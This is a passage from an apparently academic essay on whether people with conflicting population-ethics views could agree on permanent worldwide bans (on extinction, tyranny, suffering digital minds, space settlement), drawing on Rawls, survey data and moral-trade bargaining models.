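- **Civilisational virtues.** Humanity is like an adolescent who risks a whole life for the sake of the next few hours. Neglecting the danger shows a lack of patience and prudence.
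- **Cosmic significance.** Earth may be the only place in the universe with intelligent life, or with any life at all.

People who accept different grounds can all support a ban on killing everyone, but they will disagree about universal childlessness. Ord acknowledges that humanity could end without harming anyone alive, for example if everyone painlessly disappeared at the end of a natural lifespan. The ground based on the present would not count against such an ending. The grounds based on the future, the past and cosmic significance count against it about as strongly as against mass murder. Whether the ground based on virtue counts against it depends on how the last generation made its choice, since people might decide to have no children after careful and patient thought.

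Even people who hold suffering-focused views could give some weight to cosmic significance. If only humans respond to moral reasons, only they can deliberately relieve the suffering of other animals. A strict negative utilitarian would still want to know whether humans are likely to relieve more suffering than they cause.

### What would be on the list

The table brings together the verdicts of the three families of moral views on the test acts.

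| Test act | Total utilitarian | Suffering-focused | Person-affecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing everyone | Catastrophe | Good if it prevents enough suffering, otherwise bad | Catastrophe |
| Everyone choosing childlessness | Catastrophe | Good if it prevents enough suffering | Bad only if the last generation suffers |
| Permanent world tyranny | Catastrophe if most lives are worse than no life at all | Catastrophe if the misery is severe enough | Bad for people now alive; versions differ about later generations |
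| Unlimited settlement of space | Very good | Catastrophe unless happiness can outweigh the suffering | Neutral, or bad if happy lives can't offset miserable ones |
| Happy digital minds | Very good | Good, or neutral if only suffering counts | Neutral |
| Suffering digital minds | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe, except for presentists and necessitarians |
| Ban on leaving the solar system | Catastrophe | Good, unless settlement would be good | Nearly neutral on most versions |

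Condemnation is closest to unanimous for killing everyone, making people miserable under a permanent tyranny, and creating vast numbers of suffering minds. The signatories would have to leave out universal childlessness, space settlement and the ban on leaving the solar system, because each is a catastrophe under one view and unobjectionable under another. They would have no reason to list the creation of happy digital minds, which is not bad in itself under any of the three views.

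Only the tyranny is objectionable on every version of all three views, provided that the alternative is a free world of the same size and most people under the tyranny are miserable. Even narrow person-affecting theorists, who may not object to its later centuries, object to what it would do to people now alive. But this agreement depends on the misery, because none of the three views requires its holders to object to a permanent dictatorship that keeps its subjects happy, though many people who value freedom would.

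Presentists and necessitarians have no objection in principle to creating suffering minds, but they might still join a ban if they also accepted the asymmetry or feared what the makers of such minds would do next.

Strict negative utilitarians would reject the ban on killing everyone if they thought the killing would prevent more suffering than it caused, unless they also recognised a right to live or saw enough benefit in cooperation. Someone who recognises the right would keep the ban even if she had the power to break it, and so passes Rawls's test, whereas someone who cooperates only for fear of retaliation fails it.

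A list of these three acts could be neutral in justification, since each signatory can support it without accepting anyone else's values, but its effects would not be neutral. Keeping humanity alive leaves open the possibility of settling space, which total utilitarians want and many people with suffering-focused views fear. The list would not, however, protect total utilitarians against a permanent ban on leaving the solar system.

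### Who has to agree

If any one person could veto entries, the list might be empty. Followers of Rawls require agreement only among reasonable people. Matthews (2023) gives two of their definitions of "reasonable" in *The shallow ecology of public reason liberalism*. Martha Nussbaum counts citizens as reasonable if they respect other citizens as equals. Jonathan Quong counts them as unreasonable if they deny that society should be a fair system of cooperation, that citizens are free and equal, or that reasonable people will continue to disagree.

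Matthews objects when theorists add conditions to the definition of "reasonable" to get the result they want. He criticises Simon Hailwood for in effect requiring reasonable people to respect nature as something with purposes of its own. If that were allowed, a philosopher with a controversial view about abortion could declare everyone who rejected it unreasonable. The same objection applies to a permanent prohibition. If reasonable people are defined partly as those who think human extinction would be bad, their agreement that it would be bad follows only from the definition.

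The simpler definitions don't have this defect, and they still exclude anyone who would kill everybody, because such a person plainly doesn't treat others as free and equal, whatever their theory of value. But these definitions don't exclude a negative utilitarian who would never hurt anyone, thinks a world without people would be better and hopes to persuade others to have no children, or a total utilitarian who hopes to persuade everyone to let happier machines replace them. The signatories can therefore ignore objections to a ban on mass murder without assuming any view about population ethics, but they can't dismiss objections to a ban on peaceful extinction in the same way.

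### Animals and digital minds

Rawls's followers also hold that coercive laws must be justified by values that all reasonable citizens can accept, a requirement known as public reason. Matthews argues that this rules out laws based on the intrinsic value of nature, since many reasonable people think that a forest matters only for what it does for humans. He mostly sets animals aside, describing animal liberation as a fairly narrow extension of human-centred ethics. But he notes that a follower of Kant or Locke could be thoroughly reasonable and still believe that only beings with reason have moral status.

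That would be a problem for the ban on creating suffering minds. A Kantian of this kind could deny that a digital mind with the abilities of a mouse has any moral claim, however much it suffers. Other reasonable people doubt that software can feel anything. Citizens who want the ban because the suffering is bad in itself would then be relying on a view that others reject.

Derek Bell and Mark Michael argue that public reason applies only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, so a legislature could protect a national park for its own sake. Matthews replies that ambitious environmental policies nearly always affect basic freedoms and the distribution of wealth, so public reason applies to them too. His reply is even more convincing for a permanent ban enforced worldwide, which would restrict what anyone could ever do with a computer.

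The ban would have a better chance of agreement if it covered only digital minds with roughly human abilities. A Kantian should give moral weight to any being that can reason, whatever it is made of. If people can one day be copied onto computers, any citizen might also worry about becoming a victim. But this narrower ban would permit unlimited suffering in simpler minds, which may be cheaper to create in large numbers, so many people with suffering-focused views would think it left out most of the danger. Matthews concludes that a liberalism openly based on a wider moral theory can do better for nature than public reason can. The same is probably true for digital minds, but a ban justified in that way would no longer have neutrality of justification.

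### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls's best-known method for reaching agreement is a thought experiment called the original position. People choose principles of justice for their society without knowing their own place in it, their conception of the good or which generation they belong to. They must choose principles they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

Porter and Gibbons argue in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that the parties in Rawls's original position would be greatly concerned about existential risk, since no generation wants its predecessors to have been careless with its survival. Rawls also mentions a principle that comes before the basic liberties and requires that citizens' basic needs be met, at least to the extent necessary for them to understand and use their rights. Existential risk threatens people's lives as well as their ability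 to meet those needs.

Porter and Gibbons also doubt that democracy always minimises existential risk. They cite evidence that most voters know little about policy and have little incentive to learn, and that politicians seeking re-election favour visible short-term benefits. They conclude that people in the original position have a significant reason not to make equal political liberty (such as one person, one vote) a requirement of justice. Societies could then experiment with other liberal systems, such as choosing legislators by lot or giving better-informed citizens more influence.

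Porter and Gibbons don't claim to know that any other system would do better, or that their reason is decisive once everything else is considered, including the self-respect that equal political rights support. They would keep the other basic liberties and rule out autocracy. They also accept, at least for the sake of argument, that existing democracies outperform existing non-democracies.

They define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys humanity's ability to develop and exercise two capacities: a sense of justice, and the ability to form and pursue a conception of the good. This definition is useful for a list of prohibited acts because it covers killing everyone and a permanent, oppressive tyranny without requiring a judgment about how much any life is worth. It seems to cover universal childlessness as well, but it doesn't address suffering minds that aren't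 human.

The original position, however, is not neutral about population ethics. Porter and Gibbons explain that the people choosing represent a generation that actually exists, not everyone who might have existed. A total utilitarian could object that this leaves out the people who will never live if humanity dies out, who make up nearly everyone with something at stake. A strict negative utilitarian could object that it leaves out animals. The wide agreement depends partly on deciding in advance whose interests the people choosing represent.

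The case for political experiments also counts against making any one enforcement system permanent. If nobody knows which institutions best reduce existential risk, people have a strong reason to keep the power to replace the ones that enforce the ban.

### How much risk is too much?

People rarely set out to kill everyone, so a useful ban would also have to cover acts that merely risk it. A presentist and a total utilitarian who both signed a ban on killing everyone could still disagree about which risks to forbid. Suppose an experiment would save a million lives but has some chance of killing everybody. A presentist who counts the eight billion people now alive would forbid it if the chance were above one in 8,000. A total utilitarian who also expects 10^16 future lives would forbid it above one in ten billion. If scientists put the chance at one in a million, the presentist would go ahead,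 while the total utilitarian would consider the experiment 10,000 times too dangerous.

They could write a figure into the treaty, but any figure between those two would be a compromise rather than something each already believed. They would also disagree about how much surveillance and expense the figure justified.

The signatories must then agree on how to estimate the chance. Rawls says that agreement on principles of justice is "worthless" without agreement on how to assess evidence. He would limit people to common sense and uncontroversial scientific findings. Porter and Gibbons think that asteroid impacts, nuclear war and engineered pandemics meet this standard as sources of existential risk, but they treat AI with the wrong values as still in dispute. Enforcers who could act only on uncontroversial evidence might have to wait until it was too late to prevent a new kind of disaster,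 but if they could act on disputed estimates, the ban might cover far more than a signatory had agreed to.

### Bans that people have already supported

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, is the closest existing example. Almost every country has joined it, and it has no end date. Its preamble says that using such weapons would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", but gives no moral theory to explain why. Governments and their advisers had several reasons for supporting a ban. When President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, he said that biological weapons could cause global epidemics and harm the health of future generations. Matthew Meselson, a biologist who had pressed for that decision, also argued on strategic grounds that the United States had no interest in pioneering a cheap weapon of mass destruction that others could copy.

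The Biological Weapons Convention is good evidence that countries with very different ideologies can agree on a prohibition, but weaker evidence that they will keep it. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. The convention has no inspectors, and a country can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Governments might have been much slower to sign a ban they could not cheat on or leave.

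In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Some of the scientists had worked towards creating such organisms. They argued that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of humans, animals and plants, and spread with few predators to stop them. These reasons should appeal to a total utilitarian, a presentist and someone who values nature for its own sake. The scientists proposed that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Much like Sunstein's judges, they agreed to avoid a particular act for a modest reason.

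The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published in September 2025, gathered supporters with a wider range of concerns. It warns of engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and violations of human rights, and people can sign it because of any one of these. But it leaves governments to decide where the lines should be, so its supporters have agreed that some acts should be prohibited without agreeing on which ones.

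## How far people in fact agree

A permanent ban would bind billions of people who have never chosen between total utilitarianism and its rivals. Researchers have surveyed some of them about extinction, suffering and the creation of new minds, but it is easy to read too much into the results. People who agree that an outcome would be bad may not want governments to ban the acts that cause it, and those who do may still want later generations to be able to lift the ban.

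### Whether extinction would be bad

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said it would. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked about extinction within the next 100 years and allowed a third answer, "neither good nor bad". In two American samples (185 and 251 people) and one Chinese sample (143 people), between 66 and 70 per cent called it bad, 21 to 27 per cent said neither, and about 7 to 9 per cent called it good.

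Most participants pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering, though on average they thought even painless extinction would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Many people therefore seem to oppose extinction on more than one of Ord's five grounds. The results support a ban on killing everyone more strongly than a ban on universal childlessness, which few participants are likely to have had in mind.

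Schubert and colleagues also tested Parfit's prediction that most people would see a greater difference between peace and near-extinction than between near-extinction and extinction. Their smaller catastrophe kills 80 per cent of people, to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, 80 per cent dead and everyone dead. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which was worse, the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent dead or the step from 80 per cent dead to everyone dead. Some participants read a changed version of the story. The table shows the percentage who chose the second step.

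| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras die, not people | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| People become sterile but don't die | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder about the long-term future | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants have a very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The samples had 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 people, split among the versions. Parfit was right about the public, most of whom gave the answer a presentist would give. Most people who read about a very good future gave the total utilitarian's answer instead. In the separate group of 183 Americans, those who expected a better future also thought extinction would be worse (correlation 0.51). Some of the public's disagreement about extinction may therefore be about what the future will be like, and evidence could reduce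 that disagreement.

But the version with the very good future changed several things at once. It described a long future without war, crime or sadness, and told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. People who changed their answer may have cared about the culture and not the happy lives. None of the versions described a mostly happy future in which some people suffer severely, the case that most divides total utilitarians from people with suffering-focused views.

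The sterility version is closest to universal childlessness, but nobody in it chooses to be sterile. It doubled the percentage of people in Britain who thought the last step was the worse one, while the American rise wasn't statistically significant. These percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes in another order. When they are included, only 19 per cent of those who read the original version in Britain thought the last step was the worse one.

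People who agree that extinction would be bad may not be willing to give up much to prevent it. In one of Coleman and colleagues' American samples, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another American sample ranked extinction against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent but said it would have to be 30 per cent for prevention to be the top priority. The Chinese medians were 15 and 40 per cent. In an experiment with 568 Americans, a short course in expected value didn't change how participants ranked extinction against other problems. A poll about a permanent ban could easily exaggerate support for it if the question didn't mention what enforcement would cost.

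### How much more suffering counts

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people, some constantly having experiences like falling in love and the rest constantly having experiences like torture. They said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than that it didn't. The average answer was 76 per cent, or about three happy people for each unhappy one.

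Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so the researchers ran another version in which both experiences were mild and told participants that the two were equally intense. The average fell to 62 per cent, and the most common answer was 51 per cent, which gives happiness and suffering almost equal weight.

These averages imply that suffering gets about 3.1 and 1.6 times the weight of happiness. If 1 per cent of people in a settled universe suffered, only someone who gave suffering more than 99 times the weight of happiness would judge settlement bad. The average participant would apparently welcome it. But an average can hide a minority who would not. If half of a group answered 51 per cent and half answered 99, the average would be 75, but the second half would be close to opposing settlement. The real answers varied less, with a standard deviation of 17 points compared with 24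 in this example.

People also seem to be more cautious about acts than about outcomes. In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues found that participants required more happiness to press a button creating a population than to call its existence good. They also describe an earlier pilot in which 14 people imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similar pleasure. Nobody would press it, and all but one said that no number of beneficiaries would be enough. Fourteen people are far too few to generalise from, and hurting someone who already exists differs from creating someone who will suffer. But a prohibition governs acts, so anyone designing one should give more weight to whether people would act than to whether they would call the outcome good.

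### Whether people value new happy lives

Caviola and colleagues also asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. Participants rated how adding one person would change it, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no change. Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.1 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.1, so participants gave the two changes about equal weight. An experiment with 369 people found the same symmetry whether the world started empty or with ten billion people.

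On average, then, participants rejected both Narveson's neutrality about happy people and the asymmetry. In a 2019 survey by the economist Dean Spears, described by Caviola and colleagues, only 15 per cent of respondents accepted a strict asymmetry when considering a couple deciding whether to have another child. Person-affecting views may be more common among philosophers than among the public. Other evidence is less clear. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether a new happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, barely above the midpoint.

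Someone can value one more happy person without wanting 10^32 of them. In another experiment, 789 Americans compared civilisations lasting millions of years, with several Earth-like planets available and no overpopulation. About half compared happy civilisations and the rest compared unhappy ones. In the table, scores above 4 favour the larger civilisation.

| Populations compared | Everyone happy | Everyone unhappy |
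|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Participants slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion, and their median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. This suggests that the public may not share total utilitarians' enthusiasm for settling space. But several participants mentioned crowding in their comments, although the instructions had ruled it out. The instructions also didn't rule out other human populations elsewhere. The results for unhappy civilisations are more useful for writing a list of prohibited acts, because participants opposed the larger population more strongly as the numbers grew.

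Even that opposition depends on the wording. In one experiment, 482 participants compared 1,000 people in the worst suffering imaginable, at −100, with a civilisation that contained the same people plus another 1,000 at −90. On average they preferred the larger civilisation, apparently because its average welfare was slightly better. But when the researchers asked in general terms about adding unhappy people in such a case, participants said it was bad. A poll could therefore make the public seem to favour or oppose creating suffering minds, depending on how it presented the choice. Summarising two expert evaluations, Reinstein calls the experiments a strong start but wants follow-up studies before anyone draws confident conclusions about the public's views.

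### Support for banning new kinds of minds

In the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, Americans rate how far they agree with a statement supporting a worldwide ban on developing sentient robots or AIs. In the first survey, in 2021, 58 per cent agreed. The median forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus had predicted 24 per cent.

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in late 2024 the figure was 66 per cent among 1,099 adults selected to match the census. It was 57 per cent in a second sample of 1,510 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. Both percentages exclude people with no opinion. Many participants in the studies of extinction also came from Prolific, so those results could be off by a similar amount.

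It is less clear whether support is growing. Pauketat and colleagues give 62 per cent for 2023, but Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report 69 per cent for the same year. The gap between these figures is larger than the apparent rise from 2023 to 2024. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues also report 63 per cent support for banning AI that is smarter than humans.

The statement about sentience doesn't specify whether the new minds would be happy, so it also covers happy digital minds. None of the three families of moral views condemns creating such minds in itself, and a total utilitarian who expected them to flourish would think the ban a catastrophe. People might support the ban because they fear that the minds would suffer, fear powerful machines, or think nobody should create such beings at all. Many supporters may also think they are giving up very little, since only 35 per cent of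 the representative sample believed that sentient AI is possible, 25 per cent thought it impossible, and 40 per cent were unsure.

*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 71 per cent of participants supported a global ban on AI-enhanced humans, 72 per cent supported one on robot-human hybrids, and 59 per cent opposed uploading human minds to computers. Many of these people would presumably object if machines replaced humanity. But they were judging technologies, not whether a world of happier machines would be better than a world of humans, which is the total utilitarian's question.

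### What experts have agreed on

None of the 100 questions in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, listed in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, is about population ethics. Of the 1,785 philosophers who completed the survey, about 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, which includes total utilitarianism and many views that disagree with it about extinction. 39 per cent thought that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 27 per cent rejected this. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* invites philosophers to take a survey that is much more relevant to the dispute. It raises the questions of whether extinction would be good, bad or neutral, and whether it matters if a new species of humans replaces us or if everyone freely chooses extinction.

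In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues 2021), twenty-nine philosophers, economists and other researchers reached an agreement about population ethics. Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is that enough lives barely worth living would be better than any population of very happy people. Many philosophers have rejected total utilitarianism because it implies this conclusion. The twenty-nine agree that a theory can be adequate even if it has this implication, and that its other features matter and may be decisive. They also agree that the fact that many plausible principles lead to the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent.

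The signatories say they neither endorse nor oppose the Repugnant Conclusion, total utilitarianism or any population policy. They also take no position on whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour. Some distrust intuitions about very large numbers. Others think such enormous populations could never exist, or that the idea of a life worth living is too unclear for the conclusion to be a useful test. Some signatories reject arguments that others rely on, so their agreement is what Sunstein calls "incompletely theorised".

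The 29 signatories agreed only about how to do research, however, and they aren't a representative sample of experts. Their agreement gives negotiators a reason not to dismiss total utilitarians at the outset, but doesn't help them decide which acts to forbid. The public may also be less open-minded than the signatories. In one of Caviola and colleagues' experiments, 213 participants on average preferred 1,000 people at happiness level 100 to a billion people at level 50, even though lives at level 50 would be far better than barely worth living.

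### Asking whether a ban should be permanent

The AIMS statement on a global ban gives no duration. In the 2023 survey, 49 per cent of participants thought AI was developing too fast, and some of those who supported the ban may have wanted only more time. If half of the 66 per cent who supported the ban in 2024 wanted later generations to be able to repeal it, only 33 per cent would support a permanent ban.

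To measure support for permanence, researchers could describe a single act, such as creating a billion suffering digital minds, and ask:

1. Would the result be good, bad or neither?
2. Should governments ban the act worldwide, if enforcement required inspecting every large computer?
3. Should the ban last ten years, last until a large majority of countries repeals it, or last forever with no way to repeal it?
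4. Would you still want it to last forever if AI systems would go on enforcing it even after everyone alive had come to think it a mistake?
5. If people who share your values gained enough power to repeal the ban, should they keep it?

The last question is Rawls's test for telling an overlapping consensus from a truce. Repeating the questions for happy digital minds, universal childlessness and space settlement would show whether people want every ban to be permanent or only bans on the acts they think worst. It would also help to ask participants again after they had heard opposing arguments, because in several of these experiments a short prompt to reflect, or to consider the long term, changed people's answers.

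Each participant would have to consider every act on the proposed list, because separate polls could show a large majority for each item even if most people rejected the list as a whole. If 70 per cent supported a permanent ban on killing everyone, 70 per cent supported one on tyranny and 70 per cent supported one on creating suffering minds, the share who supported all three could be anywhere from 10 to 70 per cent.

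## Bargaining where agreement fails

Even if nearly everyone supported permanent bans on killing everyone, on miserable tyrannies and on the mass creation of suffering minds, they would still have to decide whether people may settle space. Total utilitarians and many people with suffering-focused views each think the other side's answer would be a catastrophe. They could look for a fair way to bargain instead of a criterion that both accept. The bargaining procedure might be neutral between moral views even if every rule it could produce favours one of them.

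### Trading on moral disagreement

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two friends. Victoria avoids meat because farm animals suffer, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will start giving 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the deal makes the world better. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade made possible by differences in moral views.

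People with opposite aims can trade too. If one person is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and another is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against it, the two gifts largely cancel out. Both may prefer to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam.

The main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul has really stopped eating meat, and also that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Contracts and penalties can help with the first problem, but Ord thinks they can't solve the second.

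In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) applies similar reasoning to the far future. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, and the two groups are racing to control the first AGI. Each group has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race is worth 50 to each. They could instead agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Tomasik supposes each group would value this at about 60.

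He takes the same attitude to space. He would let others settle it and hopes that in return they would maintain safeguards against suffering. This doesn't require him to see any value in what they want to build.

Some people would still rather fight than compromise. Suppose someone thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. A 50 per cent chance of getting all the available matter, M, is worth M²/2 to them, while half the matter for certain is worth only M²/4. Tomasik thinks people like this are rare.

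### Dividing up the galaxies

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, suggests one bargain in which people with common-sense moral views could build their utopia in the Milky Way and total utilitarians could have all the other galaxies within reach. The Milky Way has at most about 400 billion of the roughly 10^22 star systems available, so the total utilitarians would give up less than a ten-billionth of what they want. If one galaxy is enough for people with common-sense views, each side gets nearly 100 per cent of what it wants, compared with an expected 50 per cent from an even fight.

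The gain is so large because one side is easy to satisfy. Suppose instead that both sides value every extra star as much as the last, and each thinks the other's use of a star is worthless. An equal split then gives each side 50 per cent, the same as the fight, so they gain only by avoiding the losses from fighting. Forethought expects this case to become more common, because very rich people will already have satisfied the desires that take few resources. That is a reason to bargain early, but a long period of reflection would delay bargaining.

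Groups that disagree about what is valuable can still gain from bargaining if the same resources can serve both. If one group values only bliss and the other mainly wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. Groups that seem alike may have less to trade. Two groups that value worship but have different gods can't find an activity that honours both gods. For the same reason, two total utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are best might gain less from a deal with each other than either would from a deal with someone who wants to reduce suffering.

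Dividing the galaxies does little for suffering reducers, because they don't have much use for galaxies of their own and care about the suffering in everyone else's. They need some influence over what the other settlers do. Tomasik suggests that they could give up stars they might otherwise have won in exchange for the other settlers' promise to use computer programs that don't suffer, even if these take slightly more resources to run.

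### One bargain with three defaults

Suppose unrestricted settlement of space is worth 100 to total utilitarians and −100 to suffering reducers, and a permanent ban is worth 0 to both. Settlement with strict safeguards against suffering is worth 95 to the total utilitarians, because the safeguards slow settlement, and −1 to the suffering reducers, because the safeguards miss some suffering. Each group measures value on its own scale, and they can bargain without comparing the scales.

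The default is what happens if the two groups can't agree. It might be a contest in which each group has an even chance of imposing its first choice, or it might be one of the two extreme policies.

| Default | Worth to total utilitarians | Worth to suffering reducers | Who would accept safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even contest | 50 | −50 | Both |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | Only total utilitarians |
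| Unrestricted settlement | 100 | −100 | Only suffering reducers |

Both groups do better with safeguards than with a contest as long as the total utilitarians' chance of winning is between 1 and 95 per cent. The groups can therefore disagree widely about who would win and still make a deal.

If the ban is the default, suffering reducers will refuse safeguards unless they get something in return. Ord notes that tossing a coin between two projects can sometimes rescue a failed trade, but it can't here, because suffering reducers like no available option better than the ban. A side payment could work, because the total utilitarians stand to gain 95 and could fund something that suffering reducers value at more than 1, such as an end to factory farming. If unrestricted settlement is the default, the suffering reducers must instead offer something worth more than 5 to the total utilitarians,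 and they may not have anything like that.

The default therefore determines who has to make concessions, and the two groups will disagree about what the default is. Suffering reducers can say that a ban would keep life as it is, while total utilitarians can say that it would end a freedom people have now. A fair procedure would need a neutral way to choose between these descriptions, but choosing either would give one group most of what it wants.

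Treating the contest as the default avoids that choice but favours the stronger side. A standard method, due to the mathematician John Nash, is to choose the option that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the default. In an even contest, that option is safeguards. If the total utilitarians had a 94 per cent chance of winning, it would be a lottery with about a 37 per cent chance of unrestricted settlement and safeguards otherwise. This lottery is worth about −38 to the suffering reducers, although only the odds of winning have changed. Tomasik accepts that power determines how much each side gets in a compromise, and sees no way around it. The result could have neutrality of justification, but it would be a modus vivendi, and the weaker side would have little reason to call it fair.

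The safeguards also have to work. If they have a probability q of failing completely, they are worth −1 − 99q to the suffering reducers, which is still better than an even contest when q is below about 49 per cent. But the total utilitarians would gain 5 if the safeguards failed, so they have a reason to let them fail. Distance makes checking harder. Tomasik estimates that sending a message from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster to its centre and getting a reply would take about 110 million years, so he thinks the easiest time to make a deal is before the first ships leave. Forethought is more hopeful that superintelligent AI could make contracts that nobody can break.

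### Threats

Bargaining gives an advantage to anyone who can credibly threaten to make things worse. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't care at all. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives them to her, he will probably think the world is worse than if he had never had to deal with her.

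If the ban on settlement is the default, it protects suffering reducers because they can refuse any alternative. But a ruthless faction could commit itself to creating suffering minds unless the suffering reducers allow unrestricted settlement. They value the threatened outcome at −300 and unrestricted settlement at −100, so they would have a reason to give in.

People who give suffering a lot of weight have the most to fear from threats that someone carries out. Suppose that 1 per cent of all resources go to producing suffering in this way, the rest go to producing happiness, and a unit of resources produces as much of one as of the other. A total utilitarian would think the future had 98 per cent of the value it could have had, but someone who gives suffering 1,000 times the weight of happiness would think it about nine times as bad as the best future is good. A similar problem arises for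 people who think there is a limit to how good the future can be but no limit to how bad, if they count the good and the bad separately.

Forethought doubts that a ban on threats would obviously be acceptable to all sides, or stable. People who care little about anything others could threaten would lose a source of power and might want compensation. Threats are also hard to define without an agreed default. Suppose someone demands money in return for not founding a colony in which a few people will suffer. This looks like extortion if settlers need permission, and like an ordinary sale if they have a right to go. Ord mentions a milder case, in which someone who thinks animals don't matter starts eating meat, hoping others will pay him to stop.

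However, the parties may not need a general ban. If they have already agreed to forbid creating vast numbers of suffering minds, that rule also forbids carrying out the worst threats. Total utilitarians then have an extra reason to want it strictly enforced, since they too could be extorted.

### Those who can't bargain

The settlers who would suffer despite the safeguards have no part in the deal. If unrestricted settlement would make a trillion people suffer severely and safeguards would protect 99 per cent of them, ten billion people would still suffer, which is more than are alive today. The suffering reducers would have accepted this on the settlers' behalf to avoid something worse.

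Ord stresses that moral trade is sure to improve the world only according to the moral views of the people who trade. He thinks that if people of all moral views take part, it is very unlikely to do more harm than good according to other people's views. But that doesn't guarantee much to animals, digital minds and future people, who can take part only through others who happen to care about them.

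Forethought points out that many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others, which chickens can't do. People could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, though the servitude might still be bad. And those who never come to exist can't complain about not existing.

Trustees could represent all of these groups, but any way of dividing seats among them assumes an answer to the moral question the bargain was supposed to avoid. If each of the 10^32 people who might live in space counted as much as a person alive now, their trustees would outvote everyone else. Representing only people who will exist whatever happens would adopt the necessitarian view before bargaining began. Giving animals seats according to their numbers would greatly help people with suffering-focused views.

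### One person who is unsure

A person who is unsure which moral theory is right has a problem much like that of two people with different theories. Ord sees one important difference, that the unsure person has no default option. If there were a neutral way for one person to decide, a group might be able to use the same method and avoid the dispute over defaults.

The most popular method is to maximise expected moral value. To calculate an option's expected moral value, multiply its value according to each theory by your credence in that theory (how likely you think it is to be right), then add up the results. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, show that this method tends to favour total utilitarianism whenever enough lives are at stake, even for someone who thinks total utilitarianism is probably wrong.

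Suppose people now alive could pay to settle other planets. On the total view, the benefit grows in proportion to the number of planets. On a presentist view, settlement is bad because of what it costs people now alive, and that cost stays the same however many planets they settle. Average utilitarians may also count settlement as a loss, but that loss has an upper limit. With enough planets, the total view's benefit will therefore exceed the losses on the other views, even when the benefit is weighted by a tiny credence and the losses by a large one.

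In Greaves and Ord's example, people on Earth give up a tenth of their quality of life for a century so that 100,000 planets can be settled for 200,000 years each. Each planet has a tenth of Earth's population, with lives half as good. The net benefit on the total view is about 100 million times the loss on a person-affecting view, so someone unsure which of these two views is right should favour settlement unless their credence in the total view is below about one in 100 million. The ratio is only 99 in another example, where people give up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime welfare to cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 and humanity can expect another million years.

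Some critics would call this fanaticism and reject the method. Greaves and Ord don't think this response is unreasonable, but they suggest that an honest inquirer's credence in total utilitarianism and similar views should probably be at least 1 per cent. Following those views would then be more like insuring a house than handing money to a stranger who promises an absurdly large reward.

A bigger problem here is that they don't consider any suffering-focused views. They acknowledge that a theory can avoid being overwhelmed if its objection to settlement also grows without limit, but doubt that any serious candidate meets this condition. Suffering-focused views seem to meet it whenever a fixed share of settlers will suffer badly enough. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, likewise notes that total utilitarianism isn't the only theory with unlimited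 stakes and discusses asymmetric views.

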